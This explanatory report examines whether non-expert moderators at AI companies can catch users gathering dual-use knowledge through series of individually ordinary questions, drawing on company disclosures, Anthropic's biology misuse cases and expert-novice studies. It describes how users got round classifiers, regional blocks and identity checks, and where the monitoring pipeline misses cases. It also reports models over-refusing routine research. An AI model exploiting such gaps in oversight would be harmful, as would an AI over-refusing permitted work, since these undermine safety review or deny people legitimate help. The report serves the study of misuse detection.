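# Non-expert human moderators and the detection of gradual information-gathering in conversations with AI assistants

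## How do AI companies review conversations, and who reads them?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions on almost any subject. The companies that run them publish rules against using the answers for purposes such as planning an attack or developing a weapon, and they enforce those rules first with software and then with people. An automated system called a classifier labels a message or conversation, for example as possibly harmful. The label can flag the conversation for further checking, during which a person may read it. That person is called a reviewer, or at many companies a moderator. A non-expert reviewer is trained on the company's policies but has no specialist knowledge of the subject under discussion, which may be virology or explosives.

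Non-expert moderators can recognise a lot of misuse, such as a threat against a named person, without specialist knowledge. Gradual information-gathering is harder to recognise. The user asks a series of questions that are each ordinary on their own, but the answers together provide knowledge that the assistant would have refused to give if asked for it directly.

A harmless example shows how gradual information-gathering works. A woman has told her friends that she does not want a birthday party this year and will not help anyone plan one. One Monday, a friend asks whether she is free on the last weekend of the month. Over lunch a few days later, he asks whether lemon cake is still her favourite. The following week, when her old flatmates come up in conversation, he asks which of them she still sees. She sees no reason not to answer, so she tells him each time, and he now has a date, a cake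 and a guest list for the party. If he had asked for all of this at once and said why, she would have refused.

Someone who overheard only the question about cake would learn nothing about the party. To infer that one is planned, a listener has to hear several of the questions and know what a party requires. Even then the listener could be wrong, since a friend making conversation might have asked the same things. This is a serious problem in dual-use subjects, where the same knowledge serves beneficial and harmful ends, because a student and a person with much worse plans can type the same series of questions.

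### From a flag to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes stage by stage how the company handles suspicious conversations. OpenAI wrote it with violence in mind, and it opens with mass shootings, threats against public officials and bombing attempts. But the company also lists weapons development as a prohibited use, and it describes a single review process with no separate track for technical subjects.

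The first barrier is the model itself. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It also trains the model to answer neutral questions asked for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out operational detail. Gradual information-gathering, almost by definition, uses questions that the model is allowed to answer.

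Besides the model itself, detection systems analyse what users write and how they behave. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps), hash-matching, blocklists and other monitoring tools. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal, and a blocklist is a list of forbidden items. Both depend on a single item matching a known one, so they would not flag an ordinary question. Of the tools named, only a classifier or a reasoning model might detect a gradual series of questions, and only if the company runs it over more than one message at a time.

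OpenAI writes that "a single message may seem harmless on its own" while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, can suggest something more concerning. It says it has made ChatGPT better at recognizing subtle warning signs in long, high-stakes conversations, but it gave no figures in April for how well this works.

Once a system has flagged an account or a conversation, "trained personnel" assess the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant patterns of behaviour over time. They work on secure systems, with limited access to user information, and are bound by privacy restrictions and a duty of confidentiality. In principle, this gives reviewers the material they need to notice a series of related messages, since they can look beyond the one that set off the flag. OpenAI does not specify how far back a reviewer can look, or across how many of a user's conversations.

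OpenAI says it uses people at this stage because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance." The company therefore relies on the reviewer to judge what the user intends. When a user threatens violence, their own words usually supply much of the evidence for that judgement. In a gradual series of requests, the user may never have stated a purpose, and the evidence lies in how the technical answers fit together.

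A reviewer can dismiss a case or lower its priority if it is low in risk or within the rules, find a violation serious enough for a ban, or escalate the case to someone with more expertise or authority. When a reviewer finds that a ban is warranted, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once, and it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. OpenAI reserves in-depth investigations for a limited subset of cases with signs of potentially serious real-world harm. Investigators rate the overall risk in these cases against structured criteria, and referrals to the police happen at this stage. Users can appeal against a ban or other enforcement decision.

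This process relies heavily on the first reader, because a series of questions that builds towards something dangerous gets expert attention only if that reader sees enough in it to escalate. OpenAI says little about what equips the reader to do so, beyond training "on our policies and protocols". The outside experts it names are psychologists, psychiatrists, and specialists in civil liberties and law enforcement, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. These people are well suited to judging whether an angry user is likely to hurt somebody, but not whether five questions about laboratory technique belong together. OpenAI does say that the deeper investigation brings "additional context and expertise", but doesn't specify the field, and it mentions unnamed experts who help it tell a safe answer from an actionable one. It may well have biologists and chemists on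 call, but its April account includes no role for them between a flag and a decision.

Other omissions make the process hard to judge from outside. The account omits how many reviewers there are, whether any have scientific training, and how long they spend on each case. A reviewer with an hour can examine a case more thoroughly than one with two minutes, even under the same instructions. The account also gives no hit rate (the share of truly concerning cases that reviewers mark as concerning) or false alarm rate (the share of harmless cases they mark as concerning). The procedure is described as "trained personnel assess it in context", but without the hit rate in particular, readers can't tell how often it succeeds.

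It is unclear how many flags a person reviews. The April account reads as if a person assesses every flagged account or conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a standing policy page that the company updated six days later, states only that its team "may review flagged content". The difference could be loose drafting, or it could mean that software closes some flags by itself, which would be unsurprising for a service of this size. OpenAI's earlier and much briefer *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) doesn't settle the matter, as it mentions only a combination of automated systems and human review.

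According to the policy page, a report from a user or another outside party is a second way to trigger a review. This works tolerably well for things that other people can see, such as a post on OpenAI's developer forum or a customised chatbot in its public catalogue. It helps very little against gradual information-gathering, because usually only the person asking the questions sees the conversation.

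### What Anthropic, Microsoft and others disclose

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), an overview prepared for European regulators and covering May to December 2025, describes the company's automated classifiers but not who reads flagged conversations. The classifiers are versions of Claude, either prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of harm. This design is attractive for technical subjects because a classifier for one field can draw on knowledge that a general reader lacks. The people mentioned in the overview are trainers who review Claude's answers while the model is still in training.

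Some staff at Anthropic do specialised work. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's Threat Intelligence team identified and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of the seven areas of harm it covers. But investigators who spend weeks on an operation are in a very different position from a reviewer working through flags, so the team's existence is little evidence of how skilled the reviewers are.

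Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, found a similar pattern in Anthropic's current policies. According to the usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, a Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring. The privacy policy refers to systems that flag conversations for safety review but doesn't mention human reviewers, although Anthropic has them. Brinsa cites press descriptions of a Florida arrest report about a user who had threatened a shooting. According to those descriptions, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, and a human review team read them because they were so severe. If human review generally depends on severity, a series of mild questions is less likely to reach a reviewer. One arrest report is weak evidence for a general rule, and Anthropic has published no threshold that would confirm or refute it.

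Brinsa reports on a paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor at George Washington University, and Michael Moreno, who formerly worked at the university's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank where Aaronson is a fellow, published it on 23 November 2026. To trace this chain of responsibility, Aaronson and Moreno examined what Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Baidu say about users who seek help with violence on their websites, in their terms of service and in their technical documents. They concluded that all three companies leave the burden with users. The terms of service list what is forbidden but include almost nothing about who at the company takes over after someone breaks the rules. Aaronson and Moreno could not establish who is accountable at Baidu.

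Between December 2025 and March 2026, they also asked two versions each of Anthropic's Claude, Baidu's ERNIE and Meta's Llama the same five questions, twice. One question was who sends a conversation to a human reviewer and who decides to involve the police. Both versions of Claude answered that the model cannot flag or report a conversation, and one added that it did not know Anthropic's thresholds for review. The newer ERNIE answered that high-risk patterns go automatically to human moderators for review in real time. The older Llama described automated detection followed by human review, and the newer one declined to answer.

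These replies are very weak evidence about the companies. A language model has no access to what happens to a conversation after it ends, and it can produce a confident description of a review process whether or not one exists. ERNIE's answer illustrates the risk. Brinsa found a clause in the English-language terms for a preview of the ERNIE chatbot that lets the operator read and screen users' content, prefaced by "While we're not required to do so." Baidu may have people review conversations in real time, but the operator has not promised it.

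The study of documents is more reliable, but it covered only three companies, not including OpenAI, and looked only at violence. A company that doesn't describe its review team may still have a competent one, and perhaps keeps quiet to avoid helping people evade it. With Llama, outside developers can also build their own services on the model. In the technical summary that accompanies Llama 4, Meta tells these developers that they are responsible for reducing the risks of what they deploy. Whether anyone reads a worrying conversation therefore depends on the firm running the service, and Brinsa points out that a user would have to ask that firm.

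Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has described the reviewer's task more specifically than most companies. According to its documentation from early 2025, authorised employees may assess content that a classifier has flagged or that forms part of a potentially abusive pattern of use. They then confirm or correct the automated determination "based on predefined guidelines and policies". They work on secured computers, and a team manager has to approve each request for access. It is encouraging that a pattern across several messages can prompt a review, as a single message can. But predefined guidelines help most with patterns that their writers foresaw. Microsoft also does not carry out this human review for customers it has approved for what it calls modified abuse monitoring.

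### Safety reviewers and quality raters

Many people read conversations with AI assistants for reasons unrelated to catching misuse. In September 2026, the technology site 404 Media reported from leaked internal documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes entire conversations, and to rate and critique the chatbot's replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). The work was meant to improve the product, partly by training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) and to stop presenting itself as if it were human.

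The contractors on Project Lily were judging ChatGPT's answers, not watching for signs of danger. A safety reviewer judges what the user is doing, so the two tasks can lead to opposite verdicts on the same conversation. For example, a rater should give a high mark to a clear, accurate and friendly answer to the fourth question in a worrying series, while a safety reviewer might flag the conversation.

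Raters also see different information from safety reviewers. The contractors could not see usernames, and OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that a summary of the user's "memories" appeared above the prompt and sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for before and roughly where they might live. A rater could therefore have had some sense of a user's history, but the role was still much more limited than that of a safety reviewer, who also looks at patterns of behaviour over time and can act on an account.

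In its help pages, OpenAI lists four reasons authorised people may look at user content: investigating abuse or a security incident, providing support, handling legal matters, and improving model performance. Users can opt out of the last. OpenAI presents that use as a benefit to users, writing in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that shared content makes its models more accurate and safer. According to Constantin, Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review for users who turn on the relevant setting, after removing account identifiers, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

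The work is divided by purpose, and that division doesn't neatly match who employs the reviewers. OpenAI says that both its own personnel and outside service providers may have access to content, and that it may send portions of content to such providers "for data annotation and safety purposes". Contractors may therefore do some safety work as well. The April account refers only to "trained personnel", which could mean employees or contractors.

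### What never reaches a reader

A safety reviewer normally sees only what a machine has selected. User reports are the exception, and they hardly apply to a private series of questions. For a reviewer to catch such a series, then, three things have to happen in turn. A system has to flag it, a person has to read the flagged material, and that person has to recognise what it adds up to. In symbols,

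P(caught by a reviewer) = P(flagged) × P(read, if flagged) × P(recognised, if read).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the software flags 40 out of 100 gradual series, people read 30 of those, and they recognise half of what they read. They would catch 15. Specialists who never made a mistake would catch 30, but the other 70 would be missed however well reviewers were trained, because the software didn't flag 60 of them and nobody read the remaining 10.

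The series that do get flagged are also unlikely to be typical. Something in them set off a classifier, perhaps an alarming word or an unusually direct request, and the reviewer can see the same clue. A company that measured its reviewers only on flagged cases would be testing them on the easier ones, and a good score would be weak evidence of how well they would do with a series that contained no such clue.

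Human review, as companies describe it, mostly corrects mistaken flags. Microsoft's employees confirm or correct a determination that the system has already made. OpenAI writes in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that human oversight and other safeguards supplement its automated systems to "mitigate erroneous or disproportionate outcomes". To find conversations that should have been flagged but weren't, reviewers would have to look at unflagged conversations, and neither company describes them as doing that.

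Companies are more likely to discover that they banned a harmless user than that they missed a harmful one. A harmless user who is banned has good reason to appeal, and the appeal may reveal the mistake. If a reviewer sees nothing wrong in a gradual series of requests, or no system flags the series, the user carries on and has nothing to appeal. The company then has no occasion to learn of the error unless an investigator later comes across the account for some other reason.

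## What do published cases show about requests that look ordinary one at a time?

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report contains seven cases relevant to gradual information-gathering. One is about buying goods, one is about collecting intelligence, and five are about biology. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The descriptions are Anthropic's own, and it withholds the names of institutions and countries in the biology cases, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation against the conversations.

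### Buying goods and collecting public information

In the procurement case, a user in Russia asked Claude to look up suppliers, draft requests for quotes and prepare tender documents. The user claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, and the goods had both civilian and military uses. Purchasing departments routinely do this sort of work. Some of the requests were for building a hospital, though the customer was a unit of the Russian National Guard. Anthropic writes that weapons-related procurement is particularly hard to identify because requests like these seem "individually mundane".

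The user's purpose was much clearer in briefings to their director, which described the purchases outright as a way to evade European trade controls. Emails to suppliers concealed who the goods were for, and the user cited orders from government and defence customers. A reviewer who saw the briefings would have understood them without any engineering knowledge, but one who read only a request for a quote would have seen an ordinary price inquiry.

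Even after the investigation, Anthropic could not confirm that the final customer for some orders had any link to the Russian government or defence industry. It says it detected violations of its usage policy and its rules on supported regions (the countries where it offers Claude), but it does not say whether a classifier or a person noticed them first.

In the intelligence case, a user in China asked over dozens of sessions about one kind of advanced weapon, the firms that supply its parts and the reported owners of those firms. The user worked from open sources and commercial databases. The developers of one such weapon had publicly disclosed it only days before. A defence journalist or a graduate student could have asked many of the same questions.

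Anthropic was suspicious partly because of how much the user collected and how methodically. The user ranked sources by credibility, applied formal methods borrowed from Western intelligence agencies, and had Claude compile a 23-page report for leadership. The briefings were for restricted circulation among senior party, military or state security officials. Anthropic concluded that the user wanted to work out how the weapon was built and develop countermeasures. The collection could be valuable even if no single answer was secret, which makes this the closest of the seven cases to the birthday example.

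But the user also made the work easier to interpret by claiming to be a defence intelligence writer who led a team of three. Anthropic doesn't explain how much it would have inferred from the questions alone, or what first drew its attention to the account. In both this case and the procurement case, the user stated a profession or a purpose. Without that, a reviewer would have had far less information for interpreting the requests.

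### Five cases from biology

The first biology case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could help vaccine development or make the virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated because this combination of subject and institution was worrying, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

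The investigation traced the flagged request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, which the request alone had not revealed. The decision about that request was correct, but it didn't end the project. Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit written work from the same research.

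In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The tasks were ordinary scientific work, such as planning studies, analysing data and editing text, and the institutional setting was credible. Anthropic was concerned because the research dealt with how a dangerous virus might become more dangerous, and because the researcher had hidden their location and identity. The same knowledge could also help health authorities recognise a natural threat early. Anthropic judged that the project was in its very early phases and that Claude's help had been mainly clerical. It writes that it "discovered" the researcher but does not say how.

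In the third case, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifier did not block it, partly because the application explicitly focused on weakening a virus. But the knowledge would be just as useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus. The clearest warning signs came from the account, which had links to a network that Anthropic had already banned. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using the account, and together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

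Reading more of a user's history can mislead a reviewer when the account is shared. If a dozen strangers use it, the reviewer could easily connect questions that different people asked for different reasons and infer a plan that none of them had.

The fourth and fifth cases concerned toxins, a class of substances that includes both medicines and past weapons. In the fourth, a researcher built a catalogue of natural toxins and a system for optimising their properties, with stated goals that included new painkillers and antidepressants. Anthropic was concerned because the catalogue could also help produce harmful compounds, and because international assessments had raised worries about this kind of research in the same location. In the fifth, a researcher redesigned toxins by computer, largely for therapeutic purposes, and had asked Claude to keep some descriptions vague in official progress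 reports. Both researchers belonged to state-supported programmes.

The classifier hardly interfered with either toxin project, and Anthropic says this was by design. It built the classifier to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, while these researchers were working on novel compounds that could become a drug or a poison.

Anthropic does not claim that it caught anyone building a weapon. It describes the people in all five cases as working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It says the judgements involved are often difficult. It sees the cases as evidence that researchers associated with states of concern are evading its controls to get help with dual-use work, not that a biological threat is imminent. Speaking about the military institute, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the New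 York Times, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

After describing the toxin cases, Anthropic writes that in highly technical dual-use areas "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user", so a classifier can't allow every beneficial use while preventing every harmful one. The company concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted, through trusted access.

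Anthropic was still able to ban both toxin researchers because they had broken a simpler rule by using Claude from an unsupported region. A company can establish that without knowing what a user intends to do with a toxin. If a scientist had asked the same questions from a supported country, Anthropic would have had to decide on the content and context alone, and none of the five cases shows how it would do so.

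### Recognising, connecting and inferring intent

A reviewer who clears a dangerous series of questions may have gone wrong in any of three ways, and the seven cases help distinguish them.

The reviewer may not know that a question about a laboratory procedure has any bearing on weapons. In the birthday example, this would be a listener who has never heard of guest lists and so thinks nothing of a question about old flatmates. The grant application for weakening a virus would be hard for such a reviewer to judge, because a non-expert would probably find the stated aim reassuring and not realise that the findings might also help somebody strengthen the virus.

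The reviewer may instead understand each question but fail to connect them. They may have seen only one, or seen them all days apart and not noticed that the answers fitted together. The procurement case is the clearest example, because each request was easy to understand but their purpose emerged only alongside the briefings.

Finally, the reviewer may recognise the subject and connect the requests but still be unable to infer intent. In the toxin cases, Anthropic's investigators knew the subject, the history and the institutional background, and still could not tell whether anyone intended harm.

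These failures call for different remedies. Specialist training, or a specialist to consult, helps a reviewer recognise the subject. A reviewer also needs access to enough of the history, and enough time to read it, to connect requests. Intent is harder to judge because the evidence for it may lie outside the conversation, in which case more expertise or more time with the same text will not help.

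According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, would judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme by looking at outside evidence such as the researcher's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and other signs that the country has an active programme. A reviewer reading a flagged conversation, unlike an investigator with time to look for this evidence, will usually find only as much of it as the user chose to type.

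Sometimes even the user doesn't know what purpose their requests serve. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that ultimately aimed to produce biological weapons. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A reviewer who judged the programme by what such a scientist intended would have misjudged it.

Anthropic also says that exchanges that look beneficial can provide "clear warning signs of misuse" when someone analyses them as a whole and in context. This is consistent with its doubts about identifying intent, as long as reviewers treat a warning sign as a reason to look further. For example, a hidden location is a warning sign, but Koblentz pointed out two plausible explanations for it. The researchers may have wanted to keep their work secret, as people in a weapons programme would, or they may have wanted the best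 available tools for their careers.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it as an agent. The models failed to recognise many concealed biological threats and refused a significant share of routine research tasks. The paper's explanation is that refusals depend on the surface language of a request rather than the underlying biology. The tests did not involve human reviewers, but a non-expert who relies on alarming words would presumably make both kinds of mistake.

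### Alarm and objection

Some readers of the biology cases thought they showed more than Anthropic claimed. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, reviewed the report before its release and told the New York Times that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He wanted companies to restrict models with such abilities to trusted researchers. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read the report in advance. She warned that AI could "let bad actors hide in plain sight" behind research that seems legitimate, Volz reported.

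Weber's background gives his worry some weight, but he called the scientists weapons developers when Anthropic had left their intent open. Some news coverage did the same. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* opens by describing scientists who were using the models "to create potential biological weapons", and gives the company's caveat about intent only at the end. If journalists can overlook that uncertainty while summarising a published report, a reviewer with a queue of flags could plausibly overlook it too.

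Koblentz thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. The pathogens involved are endemic in parts of the world and threaten public health now, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own", he said, according to Gounder. He did not think the military connection was conclusive either, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops. Another expert in AI and biosecurity, who asked for anonymity, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting round regional blocks to get help that American and European scientists already have.

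These objections are strongest against treating any one sign as proof. Anthropic combined several signs before it acted and never claimed to have proved a weapons programme. Volz reported that the company chose to err on the side of caution because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences. That policy is defensible for a small number of grave cases, but if reviewers applied it to every biologist whose questions touched on a dangerous virus, they would block a great deal of useful science.

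An anonymous biologist had already complained about that problem in June, in a guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so calling something dual-use is no argument for restricting it, and anyone who wants strict regulation must first show that the balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. The post also describes the effect of the safeguards Anthropic launched with Claude Fable 5, then its top model. If every new model had to meet the same standard, the biologist wrote, people could not ask about their own health problems or their undergraduate coursework, and a history of interest in biology alone would plausibly lead to a refusal of everything.

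The remark about history shows a danger in connecting requests. A biology student's questions also build on one another towards real knowledge, because a degree is meant to teach it. A reviewer who gets better at seeing how questions fit together, but not at judging why someone asked them, will suspect more students.

Anthropic accepted part of the complaint. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and then retrained the classifier, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, though a safety margin still blocked some low-risk questions. Scientists remained worse off than other users. As Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains, the company still sent dual-use requests in fields such as virology and toxicology to a different model, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

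Refusing dangerous questions need not mean refusing as many ordinary ones as the biologist feared. In *BioTIER* (2026), most of the 52 leading models tested answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. The results also indicate that a model can refuse more of the dangerous questions without refusing more of the harmless ones. But *BioTIER* acknowledges that researchers still need to better define the threshold between harmless and dangerous information. If specialists writing a benchmark find that threshold hard to define, a non-expert reviewer is unlikely to have a precise one to apply.

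Others objected to companies drawing the line at all. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, an Associated Press story, quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who thought companies were in an uncomfortable position making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching and publishing the cases, but in remarks that Gounder quotes, he pointed out that it had done so voluntarily. No US policy requires companies to have their most advanced models assessed for such risks.

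### Cases that nobody can publish

A company can publish only what it has detected, so any series of requests that went unnoticed is missing from the record. Anthropic also writes that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, and that these cases "aren't typical misuse". Nobody can therefore calculate from the published cases what share of such series are detected.

In each of the five biology cases, Anthropic suspected a link to a government or military in a country it had banned, deliberate steps to hide a location and identity, or both, according to an NBC News passage that Common Dreams reprinted. A reviewer could understand any of these clues without knowing biology. But, as with flagged conversations in general, the clues may be the reason these cases came to light. If a user was in a permitted country and had an ordinary account and no military connection, a reviewer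 would have only the questions to judge.

For one part of its report, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, rather than starting from suspicious conversations. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder notes that Anthropic does not say how many had that potential. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 or so as potentially concerning, which is not what Anthropic wrote.

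The sweep is useful because it could pick up work that no classifier had flagged. It also suggests that an institution's name is a weak basis for suspicion, since most of the research was ordinary even in a group that Anthropic had singled out as adversarial. But it covered only activity that Anthropic could tie to those institutions, so it cannot show how much dual-use work goes on elsewhere or how often reviewers miss it.

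The published cases also leave out less-skilled actors, the group that worries many experts most. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 experts on national security, who saw the chief threat from AI as making dangerous work easier for less-skilled actors and states. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases already had training and, in several cases, institutional support. A novice would probably ask more basic questions, which could be easier for a non-expert to understand but also harder to tell apart from a student's. Anthropic does not report whether a non-expert reviewer read any of the seven cases before its investigators did, so the cases do not directly test whether such a reviewer would have noticed a problem.

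## What can a specialist see in a series of questions that another reader cannot?

Someone asks an AI assistant how cold butter should be when it goes into dough. Later they ask how many times to fold the dough, and the next day how long to leave it in the fridge between folds. A reader who doesn't bake has no reason to connect these questions, but a baker sees that the person is making croissants or a similar pastry. Folding a slab of cold butter into dough builds up many thin layers, which puff apart in the oven. Warm butter would soak into the dough and ruin the layers. Chilling the dough between folds keeps the butter firm and lets the dough relax so that it will roll out again.

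A fourth question could help the baker tell croissants from puff pastry. Both need the same butter, folds and rests, but croissant dough also contains yeast, so a question about how long the shaped pastries should rise would point to croissants. A non-baker wouldn't know to look for that question, or what to conclude if it wasn't asked.

The non-baker understands every word the user typed but doesn't know who asks such things or why. Seeing the whole conversation therefore helps them less than one might hope, because cold butter and folding are linked by how the pastry works, not by anything in the wording. So in a technical subject, having the history and the time to read it isn't enough.

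Some invented numbers show why. For each question, take the ratio r between how often croissant-makers ask it and how often other home bakers do. Each question then multiplies the odds that this user is making croissants:

odds after three questions = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × r₃.

If a baker puts the ratios at 3, 10 and 4, the questions together multiply the odds by 120. That is too high in practice, because the questions aren't independent (somebody making puff pastry would ask all three), but they do raise the odds. A non-baker doesn't know that any of the questions is typical of anybody, so they treat every ratio as roughly 1, and their odds would stay about the same even after ten more questions.

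The same knowledge can also clear a user. If somebody asks about cold butter and resting but never about folding, a baker will think of a plain tart crust. A non-baker told to watch for croissants might flag every mention of butter. In principle, then, specialists should catch more real cases and raise fewer false alarms, but whether they do so in practice has to be tested by experiment.

### Sorting physics problems

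The best-known experiment on how experts and beginners see the same material comes from *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981). The researchers gave 24 textbook problems on cards to eight advanced physics PhD students, as experts, and to eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked each person to sort the cards into groups according to how they would solve the problems. The participants had no pencil and paper, so they couldn't work out the answers first.

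The experts made 8.4 categories on average and the novices 8.6, and neither group's sorting changed much when they sorted the cards a second time. But only 5 of the 20 distinct categories appeared in both groups' sorts. All eight novices grouped two problems about rotating disks, and seven grouped two about blocks on slopes. Six of the eight experts instead grouped two problems that looked nothing alike, because the conservation of energy solves both. Six also grouped two that call for Newton's second law, which relates force to mass and acceleration.

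The novices were careful and their categories were sensible and stable, but they had no sign that they had missed anything. A non-expert reviewer could likewise file a conversation under "cooking" or "biology homework" with confidence, without realizing they had missed something.

To check their interpretation, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 more problems in which the same objects appeared under different physical laws. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. One novice sorted entirely by surface features and labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, although they are solved using conservation of momentum. A physics professor differed from the researchers' classification on one problem, and a graduate student differed on four. A fourth-year physics student was in between, grouping the problems by physical law but then splitting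 the groups by the objects involved.

The novice's mistake over energy resembles the reliance on surface language that *BioSecBench-Refusal* found in AI models.

Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them judge how difficult each problem was. The two groups circled largely the same words, and the experts' choices were almost always a subset of the novices'. This suggests that the novices had not simply overlooked the important words, so a company may not help its reviewers much by highlighting them.

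The experts and novices differed in what they inferred from those words. When two physicists explained how they chose their approach, they cited features that appear nowhere in the text, such as a "before and after situation" or an absence of outside forces. In one problem, a girl is holding a rock and then no longer holding it. The physicist took this as an abrupt change of state, which suggested conservation of momentum. Two novices who had earned an A in mechanics almost never mentioned such features. In the croissant example, "this person wants to keep the butter in separate layers" is a feature of this kind. The user never typed it, so highlighting the user's words would not reveal it.

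Experts also took longer on the first sort, averaging 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for novices. Chi and colleagues suggest that experts needed the extra time to process each problem deeply enough to find the principle. Yet experts thinking aloud usually had a possible principle in mind early (one after reading about a fifth of the problem, on average) and used the rest of the text to confirm or reject it. A specialist reviewer might similarly form a suspicion quickly but still need time to check it.

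The study by Chi and colleagues was small, but according to Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, it led to a great many follow-up studies inside and outside physics and firmly established the idea that novices sort problems by surface features and experts by underlying structure. Mason and Singh later repeated the exercise with three introductory classes, partly using the original problems, and got contrasting results, which they report in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*. Their *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task* treats expertise among more than 100 students in each class as a distribution, which is more realistic than dividing people into two types. Some non-expert reviewers will remember a good deal of chemistry from school, and a company could find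 out which ones.

The sorting task was also easier than a reviewer's in that Chi and colleagues told everybody that some of the problems belonged together and asked them to find which. A reviewer must first suspect that a user's questions are connected, and cannot look up the user's intent as one can look up the answer to a textbook problem.

### Posts that outsiders misread

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), Patton, Blandfort and colleagues had specialists and trained non-specialists label the same social media posts, a task much closer to content moderation than physics problems are. The posts were 1,851 tweets with images, from 173 users connected to a young gang member in Chicago. Each annotator decided whether a tweet showed aggression, loss or substance use.

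The specialists were two Black Chicagoans, a community member and an outreach worker, whom a local violence prevention organisation had picked for their knowledge of the area, its language and its gangs. The researchers deliberately gave them no definitions of the three labels. The other two annotators were graduate students in social work with relevant professional experience. They studied the area's history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing 20 of the users on Twitter, and labelled 100 practice posts that an expert annotator then reviewed. The students probably had more preparation in the subject than a company gives a reviewer who has to cover every subject.

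On loss and substance use the two groups mostly agreed, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.78 between their labels. On aggression they did not.

| Aggression label | First annotator | Second annotator | Disagreed on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 2.9% of tweets | 4.8% | 5.7% | 0.23 |
| Local specialists | 13.4% | 20.3% | 13.4% | 0.54 |

In 95% of the disagreements about aggression, the specialists had seen it and the students hadn't. If we count a tweet as aggressive when at least one specialist marked it, the published figures imply that at least one student marked roughly 24% of the aggressive tweets and only about 1% of the others.

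Many of the missed tweets showed hand gestures. The specialists knew, for example, that "throwing up" a gang's sign signals membership, while "throwing down" the same sign signals disrespect. The students could see the gestures, but these did not make them more likely to mark a tweet as aggressive, nor did they cause disagreement between the two students. Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-expert annotators, a common way to improve labels, would probably not have revealed the gestures' importance.

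This has an awkward consequence for any company that checks its reviewers by measuring inter-annotator agreement, meaning how far different people give the same label to the same item. The students gave the same aggression label to 94.3% of the tweets and the specialists to only 86.6%, so on raw agreement the students look better. They agreed so often because both nearly always answered no. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic such as kappa:

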